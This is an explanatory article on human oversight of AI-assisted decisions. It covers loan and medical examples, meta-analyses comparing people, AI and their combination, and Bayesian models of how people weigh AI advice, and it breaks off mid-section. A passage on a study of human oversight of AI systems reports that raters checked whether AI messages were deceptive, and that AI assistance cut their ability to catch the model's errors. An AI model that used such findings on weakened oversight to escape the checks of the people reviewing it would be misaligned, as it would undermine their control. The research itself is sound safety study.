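# Human oversight and strategic judgement in AI-assisted decisions, and their effect on decision quality

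## Who does what in an AI-assisted decision, and how its quality is measured

An AI-assisted decision is one that a person or organisation bases partly on an AI system's output. A radiologist reads a scan alongside software that estimates the chance of cancer; a judge sees a risk score before ruling on bail; a bank officer sees a predicted chance of default when reviewing a loan application. Human oversight means any arrangement in which people can check, correct, stop or restrict the AI's part in such decisions. People also shape the decisions before the AI produces any output, by working out what the possible outcomes are worth and choosing which tasks to give the AI. Near the top of an organisation, those choices become strategic judgement about goals, options and direction, where outcomes are rare, slow to appear and hard to score.

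The subject draws on older work in human factors, psychology and economics. Human-factors researchers, who study how people work with machines, encountered the problem in cockpits and control rooms, and an early scale by Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank ranked automation on ten levels. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) also divided the machine's work into four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying out the action. They pointed out that automation changes what the human operator does and can impose new coordination work. In psychology, Paul Meehl's 1954 book *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* compared clinicians' forecasts, based on their own reading of a case, with forecasts from a statistical formula. The economists Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (*Prediction, Judgment, and Complexity*, 2019) treat recent AI as a fall in the cost of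 prediction and ask what then happens to the rest of the decision.

### One loan application, part by part

Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb also drew up the AI Canvas, a one-page planning tool, which *A Simple Tool to Start Making Decisions with the Help of AI* (2018) illustrates with a home-alarm company. The canvas splits a decision into prediction, judgement, action and outcome, plus three kinds of data. It applies equally well to a loan decision (the figures here and below are invented).

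A customer asks a bank for a £10,000 loan. The input data are what the bank knows about her that day: her income, debts and repayment history. The training data are the records of past loans and their outcomes that developers used to build the bank's model. The model produces a prediction, which is an estimate of an unknown fact or future event. In this case, the prediction is an 8% chance that she will default.

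To act on that number, somebody also has to work out how good or bad each possible outcome would be, which is judgement in the narrow sense economists give the word. Suppose the bank earns £600 if she repays, loses £6,000 if she defaults, and gets nothing if it refuses her. The expected payoff of approving is then 0.92 × £600 − 0.08 × £6,000, or £72. This is more than the bank would get by refusing, so it approves. With these payoffs it should approve anyone whose chance of default is below 1 in 11, about 9.1%. If the loss on a default were £8,000, the bank would refuse her at the same 8% risk.

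This kind of judgement is needed only because the prediction is uncertain. Agrawal and colleagues give the example of card fraud. A bank approves a transaction it knows is legitimate and refuses one it knows is fraudulent, so it needs to know what each kind of mistake would cost only when it is unsure. Judgement can also affect the prediction itself. In the alarm example, cameras all over the house may be the best way to tell an intruder from the family dog, but some customers would rather put up with more false alarms than be filmed, and Agrawal and colleagues note that the value of privacy is hard to quantify.

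The action can be something other than a yes or no, such as offering £5,000 or asking for a guarantor. The outcome is whether she repays, which the bank records as feedback data for correcting the model. If the bank refuses her, it never learns whether she would have repaid, which makes these decisions hard to measure.

People can enter this chain at four places, and they are often different people. A director sets the goal, such as profit this year or a steady supply of credit to local shops, and this determines the payoffs. Somebody decides where the bank uses the AI, for instance on personal loans under £25,000 and never on mortgages. A reviewer sees the AI's output on a single case and can accept or change it. The reviewer may have private information, which means relevant facts that the AI lacks, such as a closure that the applicant's employer announced that morning. If the reviewer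 then refuses the loan against the AI's recommendation, that is an override.

Monitoring, the remaining place, is a separate job from reviewing because it involves tracking the system across many cases and over time. A reviewer who approves one applicant with a predicted 8% risk of default and sees her default has learnt almost nothing about the model, since 8 in 100 such applicants should default if it is accurate. Someone monitoring 5,000 such loans can tell whether 400 defaulted, as predicted, or 700. They can also notice drift, a change in the cases or the world that makes a once accurate system less accurate, such as a jump in interest rates.

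### Four ways to divide the work

The bank can put the same model into quite different arrangements.

The AI may advise while a person decides. The officer sees the 8%, and no money moves until she approves. Researchers have studied this set-up far more than any other. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) reviewed 106 experiments, and in more than 95% of the human-AI systems, people made the final decision after receiving the AI's input.

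The AI may instead make the decision, with a person able to intervene. For example, the system approves the loan, and an officer has until the evening to stop it. If the officer does nothing, the loan goes through, whereas it would be held up if the system only gave advice.

The bank can also split the cases, which is called selective automation. The AI might approve everyone below 3%, refuse everyone above 30%, and leave the applicants in between to officers. These cases are harder than the average application, so the officers' error rate on them is a poor estimate of what it would be on all applications.

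Finally, the AI may decide alone. Nobody reviews the individual application before or after the decision, though people still chose the goal and the threshold and may monitor the results.

Surveys of British finance give a rough idea of how common these are. In the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), firms reported some degree of automated decision-making in 55% of their AI use cases. They classed 24% of those as semi-autonomous, meaning that the system makes a range of decisions by itself but is designed for human oversight of critical or ambiguous ones. Fully autonomous decision-making made up 2% of use cases. The Bank and the Financial Conduct Authority ran the survey again in 2026 and asked about AI agents, systems that can carry out tasks for a user as well as inform a decision. Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) reports that 80% of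 the 105 firms that answered the full survey had deployed agents, mostly to support decisions that people make and execute, and 2% reported agents with broad autonomy. The two 2% figures are not comparable, because the first counts use cases and the second counts firms. Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026) reports that fewer than 10% of firms expected agents to approve customer outcomes, execute trades or initiate payments, even with planned deployments included.

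Firms describe their own arrangements in such surveys, and they may overstate the human role. A bank that buys a credit score and then makes its own decision is formally only taking advice. German applicants disputed this in a case about SCHUFA, a company that sells scores to banks. The Court of Justice of the European Union, in *The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) opposes two data processing practices* (2023), held that the score itself counts as an automated individual decision in so far as the banks give it a determining role in granting credit. EU data-protection law prohibits such decisions in principle, with exceptions. The ruling depended heavily on a factual finding by the German court that had referred the case, quoted in Verfassungsblog (2023), that a low score led "in almost all cases" to a refusal. So a person may have the formal power to decide when, in practice, the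 AI decides. Establishing who decides requires checking how often the person departs from the AI's output, and on what grounds. Even then, a low override rate is ambiguous, because it could also mean that the AI is nearly always right.

Britain's data-protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), makes a similar distinction. Under its draft guidance, a decision is solely automated when there is no meaningful human involvement, as the law firm Wiggin's *Automated decision making* explains. The ICO's *What is ADM?* gives the example of an insurer that bases a premium on a risk score without such involvement. Inside Privacy's *UK ICO Consults on Draft Automated Decision Making Guidance* adds that designing or building the system doesn't count, because the design comes before any real decision about a person. That makes sense for protecting individual applicants, but an assessment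 of decision quality should include the designers, since a badly chosen threshold affects every application.

### Accuracy and payoff

Decision quality is how well a set of decisions serves the goals behind them. The usual measure is accuracy, the share of cases the decision-maker got right. Accuracy weights every error equally, but in most of the decisions covered here, some errors do more harm than others.

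There are two kinds of error. If "positive" means that the rule predicts an applicant will default, a false positive is a good borrower whom the bank refuses, and a false negative is a defaulter whom it approves. In medicine, a false positive would be a healthy patient sent for a biopsy, and a false negative would be a patient whose tumour nobody followed up.

In this example, 900 of 1,000 applicants would repay and 100 would default. As before, the lender gains £600 on each loan that is repaid, loses £6,000 on each default, and neither gains nor loses when it refuses an applicant.

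| Rule | Missed defaults (false negatives) | Good loans refused (false positives) | Accuracy | Total payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 60 | 20 | 92% | £168,000 |
| Strict | 20 | 150 | 83% | £330,000 |
| Approve everyone | 100 | 0 | 90% | −£60,000 |

The strict rule makes 170 errors and the lenient one 80, yet the strict rule earns almost twice as much. It approves 750 good loans, which earn £450,000, and 20 bad ones, which lose £120,000. The lenient rule approves 880 good loans and 60 bad ones. Approving everyone is more accurate than the strict rule but loses money.

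The ranking depends on the costs. Moving from the lenient rule to the strict one avoids 40 defaults but turns away 130 more good borrowers, which is worthwhile if a default costs more than 3.25 times what a good loan earns. In this bank, a default costs ten times what a good loan earns, so the strict rule is better. In a bank with good collateral, where a default cost only three times what a good loan earns, the lenient rule would be slightly better. Expected payoff is the measure that takes these costs into account, because it weights each possible outcome by its probability and its value. Somebody must supply those values, however, and people who disagree about them can prefer different rules even when they look at the same table.

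The cut-off of 9.1% works only if the probabilities are calibrated, meaning that about 8 in 100 of the applicants rated 8% default, and likewise for other ratings. Suppose the model reported half the true risk for everybody. It would still rank the applicants in the right order, so a test of ranking would not detect the error, but the bank would be approving people with a true risk of up to 18%. The applicant rated 8% would have a true risk of 16%, and the bank would expect to lose £456 by lending to her.

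Calibration isn't sufficient either, because a good prediction also has to separate the cases. A model that gave all 1,000 applicants a 10% chance of default would be perfectly calibrated for this group but wouldn't help tell them apart. Since 10% is above the cut-off, the bank would refuse them all and earn nothing.

The bank's profit leaves out some things that matter, including fairness, speed and the cost of the decision process. The total payoff is the same whether the 150 good borrowers refused by the strict rule are spread evenly over the applicants or mostly belong to one ethnic group or live in one district. Speed matters when a patient or a customer is waiting. If an officer's time costs £30 a case, reviewing all 1,000 applications takes £30,000 out of whatever the review gains.

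### What to compare the result with

A measure of decision quality means little without a benchmark. The performance of a person working with an AI can be compared with three benchmarks, which are the person alone, the AI alone, and the better single source, meaning whichever of those two does better.

Vaccaro and colleagues use "human augmentation" to mean that a person with AI does better than the person alone. They use "human-AI synergy" to mean that the combination does better than both the person alone and the AI alone.

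Suppose the bank's officers, working alone, get the results of the lenient rule, and the AI alone gets those of the strict rule. When the officers are given the AI's scores, they miss 35 defaults and refuse 60 good loans, for a payoff of £294,000. That is £126,000 more than the officers would earn alone, but the AI alone would earn £330,000, so the officers' part in the decision costs the bank £36,000, excluding their pay. A bank that compared the payoff only with that of the officers alone would miss this loss and call the project a success.

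Augmentation is a weak result because, with a strong enough AI, people can achieve it without skill. If officers tossed a coin for each application, following the AI on heads and their own judgement on tails, they would earn £249,000 on average. That is halfway between the two sources and £81,000 more than they earn unaided, yet they would only have added noise to the AI's decisions. To beat the better single source, people have to follow the AI more often when it is right than when it is wrong, or contribute something it doesn't have.

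The measure of quality has to be chosen before the benchmark, because it can change whether the person or the AI counts as better. In this example, the AI earns a higher payoff than the loan officers, but the officers are more accurate, at 92% against 83%. With the AI's help, the officers' payoff on the same loans rises, while their accuracy falls to 90.5%.

Augmentation is still the right test in some settings. Vaccaro and colleagues mention cases where law, ethics or safety rules out full automation, and cases where the AI does not align with human values. If a judge must pass the sentence, the AI cannot decide alone, and the court needs to know whether judges do better with the tool than without it. Where the AI could lawfully and safely do the whole job, the stricter test applies, because the organisation could use either the human or the AI alone, whichever does better.

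The stricter test requires measuring the AI alone, on the same cases and by the same measure, which many experimenters don't do. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, assembled 1,955 comparisons between people working with generative AI and people working without it. Only 171 included a measurement of the AI alone. For the other 1,784, the published data don't show whether adding the person improved on the AI alone.

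## How much a person can add to an AI, and how much is realised

A reviewer can correct an AI only when the AI is wrong and the reviewer would be right. The number of such cases depends on how often the two err on different cases, which cannot be worked out from their separate accuracy scores.

Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, give names to the two kinds of disagreement. Opportunity is the share of cases in which the person is right and the AI is wrong. Risk is the share in which the person is wrong and the AI is right, so that switching to the person's answer would do damage. Suppose a person and an AI separately judge the same 1,000 cases:

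| | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Person right | 700 | 100 |
| Person wrong | 150 | 50 |

The AI scores 85% and the person 80%. The opportunity is 10% and the risk 15%. A perfect chooser, who took the right answer whenever either of them had it, would fail only on the 50 cases that both got wrong and would score 95%, ten percentage points above the AI alone.

The perfect chooser's gain over the better single source equals the opportunity or the risk, whichever is smaller. The AI's score is the share of cases both got right plus the risk, which is the share only the AI got right. The person's score is the share both got right plus the opportunity, which is the share only the person got right. The perfect chooser's score is the sum of all three shares, so subtracting the higher of the other two scores leaves the smaller of the opportunity and the risk.

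Very different gains are possible with the same two scores. In each row below, the AI is right 850 times and the person 800 times.

| Overlap of errors | Both wrong | Only the person right | Only the AI right | Perfect chooser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 150 | 200 | 100% |
| What chance would produce | 30 | 120 | 170 | 97% |
| As in the example | 50 | 100 | 150 | 95% |
| Complete | 150 | 0 | 50 | 85% |

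A person who is right 80% of the time still can't correct any of an AI's errors if they are wrong in every case where the AI is wrong. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) gives a reason to expect many shared errors in research: people and AI systems may rely on the same literature, datasets and conventional assumptions. A less accurate reviewer who made different errors from the AI would be more useful, because they could correct some of its errors.

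### What a reviewer has to get right

Real reviewers are not perfect choosers. Let h be the share of the 100 correctable AI errors that the reviewer overrides, and f the share of the 150 AI answers she would wrongly replace that she does replace. If she leaves the AI's answer alone whenever both are right, accuracy is

0.85 + 0.10h − 0.15f.

Review therefore helps only if h/f is greater than the risk divided by the opportunity, which is 1.5 here. A reviewer with h = 0.6 and f = 0.5 lowers accuracy to 83.5%, while one with h = 0.6 and f = 0.2 raises it to 88%. Both catch 60 of the AI's errors, so an organisation that counted only the errors its reviewers caught would rate them equally.

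If the reviewer overrides at random, h and f are equal and accuracy falls, because there are more right answers to spoil than wrong ones to fix. When both are 1, she always follows her own view, so accuracy is her own 80%.

The required ratio can also rise as the AI improves. Suppose a new version gets 50 of the 100 correctable cases right and its other answers stay the same. The AI now scores 90%, the opportunity has halved to 5%, and h/f has to exceed 3. The reviewer with h = 0.6 and f = 0.2 used to add three points and now adds nothing, although her skill hasn't changed.

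### What experiments found up to mid-2023

A 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, which statistically pools the results of many experiments, provides evidence on how often people meet this standard. They began with 5,126 papers and kept 74, published between January 2020 and June 2023. To qualify, a paper had to report the performance of people alone, the AI alone and the two together. The 74 papers covered 106 experiments, many with several conditions, which gave 370 comparisons.

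The experiments measured different things, such as accuracy, error and quality, so the review converts each result to Hedges' g. This is the difference between two average scores divided by the spread of scores (their standard deviation), with a correction for small samples. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. A negative value means the combination did worse than the benchmark.

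| People with AI, compared with | Comparisons | Average g | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| People alone | 370 | 0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| AI alone | 370 | 0.30 | −0.03 to 0.62 |
| Better single source, all tasks | 370 | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| Better single source, deciding | 336 | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| Better single source, creating | 34 | 0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |
| Better single source, where the AI was better alone | 249 | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |
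| Better single source, where people were better alone | 121 | 0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |

On average, people working with an AI did clearly better than people alone, but somewhat worse than the better of the person alone and the AI alone. The comparison with the AI alone is inconclusive because its interval includes zero.

In "deciding" tasks, people chose among set options or gave a number, while "creating" tasks were open-ended work such as writing a text. The gain in creating tasks could be chance, as there were only 34 comparisons, but the difference between creating and deciding is statistically significant. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that creative work involves much routine drafting, which an AI can take over while the person supplies the idea. In most of the decision experiments, by contrast, the person and the AI each made the whole decision.

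Only three experiments assigned separate parts of the task to the person and the AI in advance, and dividing the work did not always improve results. In one, physical therapists gave the AI feedback on particular features of a patient's case, and the AI then produced the assessment. With this feedback, the AI was 93% accurate, compared with 75% for the therapists and 87% for the AI alone. In another, people edited AI-written summaries, which scored 5.5 out of 7, compared with 5.8 for summaries people wrote themselves.

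The largest contrast in the table is between tasks where the AI alone outperformed people alone and tasks where people alone did better. MIT Sloan's *When humans and AI work best together* gives an example of each, and in both the AI alone was 73% accurate. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people were 55% accurate alone and 69% accurate with the AI. In classifying images of birds, they were 81% accurate alone and 90% accurate with the AI. Vaccaro and her co-authors hypothesise that people who are better at a task are also better at telling when to trust the AI.

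Part of the contrast may be simply because people nearly always made the final decision in these experiments. Someone who ignored the AI completely would match the better single source on the birds but fall 18 points short of it on the hotel reviews, however well they could judge the AI. This can't explain the nine-point gain on the birds, which fits the hypothesis better.

### Objections to the average

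The first round of review, recorded in Nature Human Behaviour's *Peer Review Information*, concerned a much smaller version of the paper, with 25 studies and some coding experiments using the language model GPT-3. One referee objected that organisations keep people in high-stakes decisions because they worry about rare and unusual cases, not because of average performance, and that in software even an error rate of 0.1% can be crippling. In reply, Vaccaro and her co-authors added a passage accepting that people may be worth including if they reduce rare but very costly errors, and proposing measures that weight errors by cost.

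This largely concedes the point, and the arithmetic above shows how much it can matter. Suppose each AI error the reviewer corrects would have done five times as much harm as each error she introduces. The required h/f then falls from 1.5 to 0.3, and the reviewer who lowered accuracy to 83.5% is well worth having. But this holds only if reviewers catch the more harmful errors, and average accuracy doesn't measure whether they do. The objection therefore limits what we can conclude from the −0.23, but it doesn't show that people prevent disasters.

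Another referee questioned the early label "weak synergy" for cases where a person with AI does better than the person alone. The referee wrote that a strong AI may merely improve a weaker person's performance, as Google or Word does. The authors renamed it "human augmentation".

The choice of tasks is harder to deal with. One referee remarked that researchers tend to study tasks that AI does well, which would lower the average because adding a person hurts performance most on those tasks. Vaccaro and colleagues acknowledge that the set-ups researchers choose may not represent practical use. They also left out tasks that a person or an AI cannot do alone, because there would be nothing to compare the combination with. A smaller statistical problem is that when two measured averages are close, the higher one is often ahead partly by luck, so a benchmark that always uses the higher one is slightly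 too demanding.

Publication bias, the tendency of journals to prefer positive results, probably does not explain the loss, because it would favour studies in which the combination did well. The paper's tests found no sign of it in the comparison with the better single source but did in the comparison with people alone, so the 0.64 may be too high.

The results also varied enormously. In the 315 comparisons that measured accuracy on a decision task, the combination beat whichever of the human or the AI did better alone in 140, or 44%. The average loss is therefore a poor predictor of how a particular arrangement will perform, but it is a reason to test that arrangement against both benchmarks. Thomas Malone, a co-author, told MIT Sloan that giving up on collaboration would be the wrong lesson.

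### Whether newer AI changed the result

The review is now out of date as evidence of what AI can do. In 107 of the 370 comparisons the AI was what the review calls a shallow model, meaning a relatively simple statistical one, and in 65 the researchers simulated the AI. The average effect against the better single source also rose over the period, from −0.56 for papers published in 2020 and −0.47 for 2021 to 0.01 for 2022 and 0.11 for the first half of 2023. *Confirmation bias* (2025), a paper on supervising AI, points out that the studies from 2022–23 show no overall effect in either direction. A reader in 2023 might reasonably have expected later studies to show gains.

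The automated 2026 synthesis by Vaccaro and colleagues does not support this. It covers only generative AI, and almost none of its studies were in the earlier review. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone (effect size 0.53) but worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone (−0.35, interval −0.52 to −0.18). That loss is no smaller than in the earlier review, but the two averages come from different tasks, so comparing them can't establish a trend.

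The same three researchers produced both reviews, so the new figures are not an independent replication. AI agents found the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage. The −0.35 is based only on the small share of comparisons that included the AI alone, and these may be unusual. Experiments in which people and AI handled different parts of a task had better results, but those experiments may also differ in other ways.

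### The gap in a large study of AI oversight

Shi and colleagues measured opportunity and risk directly. Their tasks resembled checks on AI systems, such as deciding whether an AI's message is deceptive or whether a household robot should refuse an instruction. They collected 35,613 judgements from 416 paid online raters on 3,957 items. Three people answered each item in each condition, and the most common answer counted as the human answer. A single reviewer would probably do worse than these groups of three.

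Without assistance, the people scored 62.5% and the AI model Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 65.3%. Only the people were right in 12.7% of cases (the opportunity), and only the AI was right in 15.5% (the risk). Someone who always chose the correct answer when either had it would therefore have scored 78.0%. Both were wrong in the remaining 22% of cases, compared with the roughly 13% expected if their errors had been unrelated, so their errors overlapped a lot.

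People still had more to add than a second AI did. Always choosing the better answer from Sonnet and another model, Gemini 3 Flash Preview, would have scored 74.9% on the test items. Doing the same with people and one of the models would have scored 78.1% or 79.1%, depending on the model. On seven of the eight sets of tasks, people corrected more of Sonnet's errors than Gemini did, although they were less accurate than Gemini overall.

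On one group of household tasks, people correctly refused 48 unsafe instructions that Sonnet accepted, while Sonnet correctly refused two that people accepted. Sonnet did better on safe instructions, correctly accepting 15 that people refused, while people correctly accepted one that Sonnet refused. An unsafe action may do far more harm than an unnecessary refusal, so accuracy may understate what people contribute here.

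How much a person could add depended partly on how the researchers chose the tasks. They kept only tasks on which a screening model scored below 70%, and rejected several on which AI was already nearly perfect. A person can add at most four points to an AI that is right 96% of the time. The 12.7-point figure therefore applies to difficult tasks and can't be generalised to all oversight.

Shi and colleagues then gave people help from an AI. In one form of this help, Sonnet supplied up to three possible answers with short reasons, in random order and without showing its confidence in them. Overall human accuracy hardly changed, at 61.7%. But on the items that Sonnet got wrong when answering alone, human accuracy was 36.7% without help and 20.6% with it. On the items Sonnet got right, human accuracy was 7.3 points higher with help. These figures imply that the opportunity falls from 12.7% to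 about 7.1%, and that even someone who always picked the better of Sonnet's answer and the assisted person's would reach only about 72.4% accuracy.

In the other form of help, Gemini split each task into smaller questions and filled in most of the answers for the person to edit. Overall accuracy was higher, at 64.5%, but accuracy on the items Gemini got wrong was 21.8%, compared with 36.2% without help. The overall figure alone would not have shown this loss of useful corrections.

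These comparisons are observational. The researchers collected data for each condition in a separate study, and their records don't establish that they assigned people at random, so some of the change may be due to differences between the groups. The AI that helped people also couldn't search the web, whereas the models answering alone could do so on two of the eight sets of tasks. On one of those two, a set of factual questions, people who saw Sonnet's suggested answers scored 26.3 points lower than people without help. That drop may be due to poor suggestions as much as to a harmful form of assistance.

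The remaining approach was to collect the human and AI answers separately and let a rule choose between them, mostly by comparing their confidence. Shi and colleagues tried 260 configurations, which combined different tasks, confidence measures, ways of adjusting those measures, and pairings of people with models. For each configuration, they picked the rule that performed best on the test items themselves, which biases the results in the rules' favour. Even so, the average result was 0.3 points below that of the human or the AI alone, whichever was better.

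Some configurations produced gains. Across all the test items, taking the more confident answer from Sonnet and the unassisted people was correct 67.9% of the time, compared with 67.0% for Sonnet alone and 79.1% for a perfect chooser. That is a gain of 0.9 of the 12.1 percentage points available.

The main difficulty is that confidence is a weak guide to whether the person or the AI is right. Given a randomly chosen pair of Sonnet answers, one right and one wrong, the right one has the higher stated confidence about 73% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. For people, the figure was 64%, with confidence measured by agreement among the three raters. Recalibrating the confidence scores didn't reliably help separate right answers from wrong ones. On the unsafe household tasks, the rule that compared confidence discarded 39 correct human answers because Sonnet had given the same wrong answer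 all five times and ties went to the AI.

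## How people weigh an AI's advice against their own information

A reviewer usually forms a view, sees the AI's prediction and then adjusts her view, rather than simply choosing between the two answers. Researchers can use probability theory to calculate how much she should adjust, and compare that with how much people actually do.

### Combining two probabilities

The calculation uses Bayes' rule, which is simplest in odds. The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it doesn't, so 75% means odds of 3 and 25% means odds of 1/3. For two independent pieces of evidence,

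final odds = starting odds × strength of the AI's evidence × strength of the person's own evidence.

The strength of a piece of evidence, or its likelihood ratio, is how many times more likely the evidence is if the event is real than if it isn't. Two pieces of evidence are independent if, once we know whether the event is real, knowing one doesn't help us predict the other.

Suppose a doctor has to judge whether a patient has a fracture, and half of similar patients have one, so the starting odds are 1. The AI puts the chance at 90% based on the scan, which is odds of 9. The doctor would put it at 25% based on the physical examination alone, which is odds of 1/3. Because the starting odds are even, the odds from the scan and the examination are also their likelihood ratios. The final odds are therefore 1 × 9 × 1/3 = 3, or a 75% chance.

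The economist David Grether proposed a version in 1980 that allows people to give evidence the wrong weight. The weights enter as exponents:

final odds = starting odds × (AI's evidence)^b × (own evidence)^d.

If b and d are both 1, this is Bayes' rule. If the doctor doubles the weight on her own evidence, the final odds are 9 × (1/3)² = 1, and she ends at 50%. If she triples it, the odds are 9 × (1/3)³ = 1/3, or 25%, which is where she was before she saw the AI's prediction. She then overrides the AI, even though it is right for three in four patients with this combination of evidence.

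The doctor can also under-respond to the AI because she gives it too little weight. In this example, halving b has the same effect as doubling d, because 9^0.5 × 1/3 is also 1. Giving the AI too much weight makes her over-respond. If her examination had suggested only a 5% chance of a fracture, the correct answer would be 32%, but with b = 2 she would arrive at 81% and treat a fracture that probably isn't there.

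### How far people move

Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid (2026), in *Learning from an Unknown DGP*, estimated these weights for advice when people don't know how it is produced (its data-generating process, or DGP). They showed 160 photographs of faces to 377 people in the United States, who estimated the chance that each person pictured was over 21. An AI then answered "More likely Over 21" or "More likely Under 21", and the participants could revise their estimates. The estimated weights were 0.51 on the AI's answer and 0.78 on the participant's first estimate. With those weights, the doctor in the fracture example would end with an estimate of about 57% instead of 75%.

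Participants' first answers were 61.8% accurate and their revised answers 66.2%, while the AI alone was 76.3% accurate. Most participants would have done better by copying the AI. Half of them knew its accuracy, including how often it was right for each age group, but they revised their answers in much the same way as the others.

People left their answer unchanged in 78.6% of cases, which the average weights don't show. The average shift towards the AI was seven percentage points across all cases, or about 33 points in the cases where people changed their answer. People who were nearly certain also moved more than Grether's formula predicts. Among initial answers of 10% or less, the average rose from 2.5% to 31.8% when the AI's verdict was "over 21".

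A simpler rule predicted the average pattern better. Under this rule, people keep their answer if the AI agrees with it and otherwise move it a little over halfway to 50%. The exponents are therefore a useful summary of how much weight people gave the advice, but a poor description of how people think.

People are also slow to learn how accurate an AI is. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026), participants who saw an AI succeed or fail revised their estimate of its accuracy in the right direction, but by only about half as much as Bayes' rule requires. Overconfidence also makes people under-respond to AI advice, according to a fact-checking experiment described later.

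### Counting the same evidence twice

An AI and the person it advises often look at the same photograph, scan or file. If two readers study the same X-ray and each puts the chance of disease at 80%, and the second has noticed nothing new, the chance is still 80%. Someone who treats the readings as independent multiplies 4-to-1 odds by 4-to-1 odds and gets 16 to 1, or about 94%. This mistake is called correlation neglect, and Benjamin Enke and Florian Zimmermann documented it in experiments on how people form beliefs.

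Counting the same evidence twice can have severe consequences when a disease is rare. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) describes a disease that affects one person in 1,000. The doctor and the AI each detect 70% of cases and wrongly flag 1% of healthy people. One flag raises the chance of disease to only 6.5%, but two independent flags raise it to 83.1%, which is a strong reason to add an AI that has its own evidence. If both flags rest on the same evidence, however, the chance is still 6.5%, and a doctor who takes the agreement as confirmation may treat a patient who is very likely healthy.

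Amin and colleagues use this problem to explain when advice harms. They prove that, for squared error and some similar measures,

improvement from the advice = value of the AI's added information − cost of the person's errors in combining it.

The added information is what a user who combines information perfectly could gain from the AI beyond what she already knows. It can be far smaller than the AI's accuracy suggests, because even an excellent AI may mostly repeat evidence she already has. Seeing more information never makes a perfect user's decisions worse, since she can ignore it, but it does make an imperfect user's decisions worse when her errors in combining it with what she knows outweigh its value.

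They then work out a case in which the person's only error is correlation neglect. The important quantity is the overlap, the share of the AI's evidence that the person already has. The table below applies their formulas to a case where the overlap is two-thirds and the person's own evidence is as precise as her general knowledge of such cases. Precision is the inverse of a signal's variance, so a more precise signal is closer to the truth on average. Errors are scaled so that the person's error without advice is 100.

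| AI's precision, relative to the person's | Error the AI's new information could remove | Error added by double-counting | Error of person with AI | Error of AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 2.6 | 4.5 | 101.9 | 142.9 |
| 1 | 9.1 | 5.4 | 96.3 | 100.0 |
| 1.25 | 13.5 | 6.6 | 93.1 | 88.9 |

Advice from the weakest AI makes the person's decisions worse, even though that AI has some information the person lacks. Advice from the AI that is as good as the person improves the decisions, and the two together do better than either alone. The person also benefits from the strongest AI's advice, but that AI would do better deciding alone.

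When the overlap is below half, even a weak AI helps a person who makes this error. Above half, a weak AI hurts her decisions, but a stronger one may help. In the table's set-up, once the overlap passes three-quarters, having the person use the AI is never the best option. She decides better alone until the AI is more precise than she is, and after that the AI decides better alone.

This theoretical result assumes a user who knows exactly how reliable she and the AI are but never learns that their evidence overlaps. If she also discounted the AI's advice, she would double-count the shared evidence less but make less use of the AI's new information. The prediction that a sufficiently good AI will do better alone results from her failure to account for the overlap. If she did account for it, she would always have something to add in this model.

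Amin and colleagues recommend training advisory AI to predict what people miss. In the Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative's *Why Adding a Human Doesn't Automatically Make AI Better*, the economist Alex Moehring similarly says that a slightly less accurate AI with independent information can sometimes serve people better than the most accurate one.

### The radiology experiment

Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, tested 227 professional radiologists for both under-response and double-counting. (Nikhil Agarwal is a different economist from Ajay Agrawal, the co-author of the AI Canvas.) The radiologists read chest X-rays of 324 past patients under four conditions: with the X-ray alone, with an AI's predictions added, with the patient's clinical history added (such as the referring doctor's notes and laboratory results), or with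 both added. The AI, an academic model named CheXpert, used only the X-ray.

One group of radiologists read different patients in each condition. A second group read every patient in all four conditions, with at least two weeks between readings of the same patient. A third read 50 patients without the AI and then again with it. The repeated readings let the researchers see how much each radiologist's estimate changed.

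Most of these conditions have no definitive test, so the researchers measured accuracy as agreement with the averaged opinion of five experienced chest radiologists. Those radiologists saw the clinical history, which the AI didn't, so this standard, if anything, put the AI at a disadvantage.

The main results concern two broad findings, airspace opacity and abnormalities of the heart and central chest. The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Its AUC was 0.85, meaning it ranked a random patient with the finding above a random patient without it 85% of the time. The best statistical combination of the radiologists' and the AI's assessments reached an AUC of 0.88, so combining them could improve on the AI alone.

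When radiologists saw the AI's predictions, the gap between their estimates and the AI's shrank by 18.3%, so they weren't ignoring the AI, but on average their estimates came no closer to the experts'. Seeing the clinical history brought their estimates 4% closer to the experts'.

The gains and losses from the AI's advice cancelled out on average. Its predictions improved the radiologists' answers when the AI was confident that a finding was absent, but made them worse when it gave a probability in the middle of the range. Advice also helped radiologists who had been uncertain and hurt those who had been confident that a finding was absent.

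Radiologists under-responded to the AI by a large margin, with estimated weights of 0.26 on the AI and 0.88 on their own assessment. In the fracture example, a doctor with those weights would end at about 40% and override the AI. But under-response can't explain why advice made some answers worse, because someone who moves in the right direction, but not far enough, still ends up closer to the right answer than she started.

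Double-counting can explain this, because it can move people in the wrong direction. In an invented case, one patient in ten has a finding. From the same X-ray, the radiologist estimates the chance at 50% and the AI estimates it at 30%. As a second reading of the same image, the AI's figure should lower her estimate. But 30% is well above the usual 10%, so if she treats it as separate evidence, her estimate rises to 79%. Even if she gives the AI a weight of only 0.26, it rises to 59%.

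Agarwal and colleagues compared three models of how the radiologists revised their estimates. The one that combined under-response with double-counting fitted best, and it alone reproduced the harm from uncertain predictions. They also sorted the cases by what double-counting should do:

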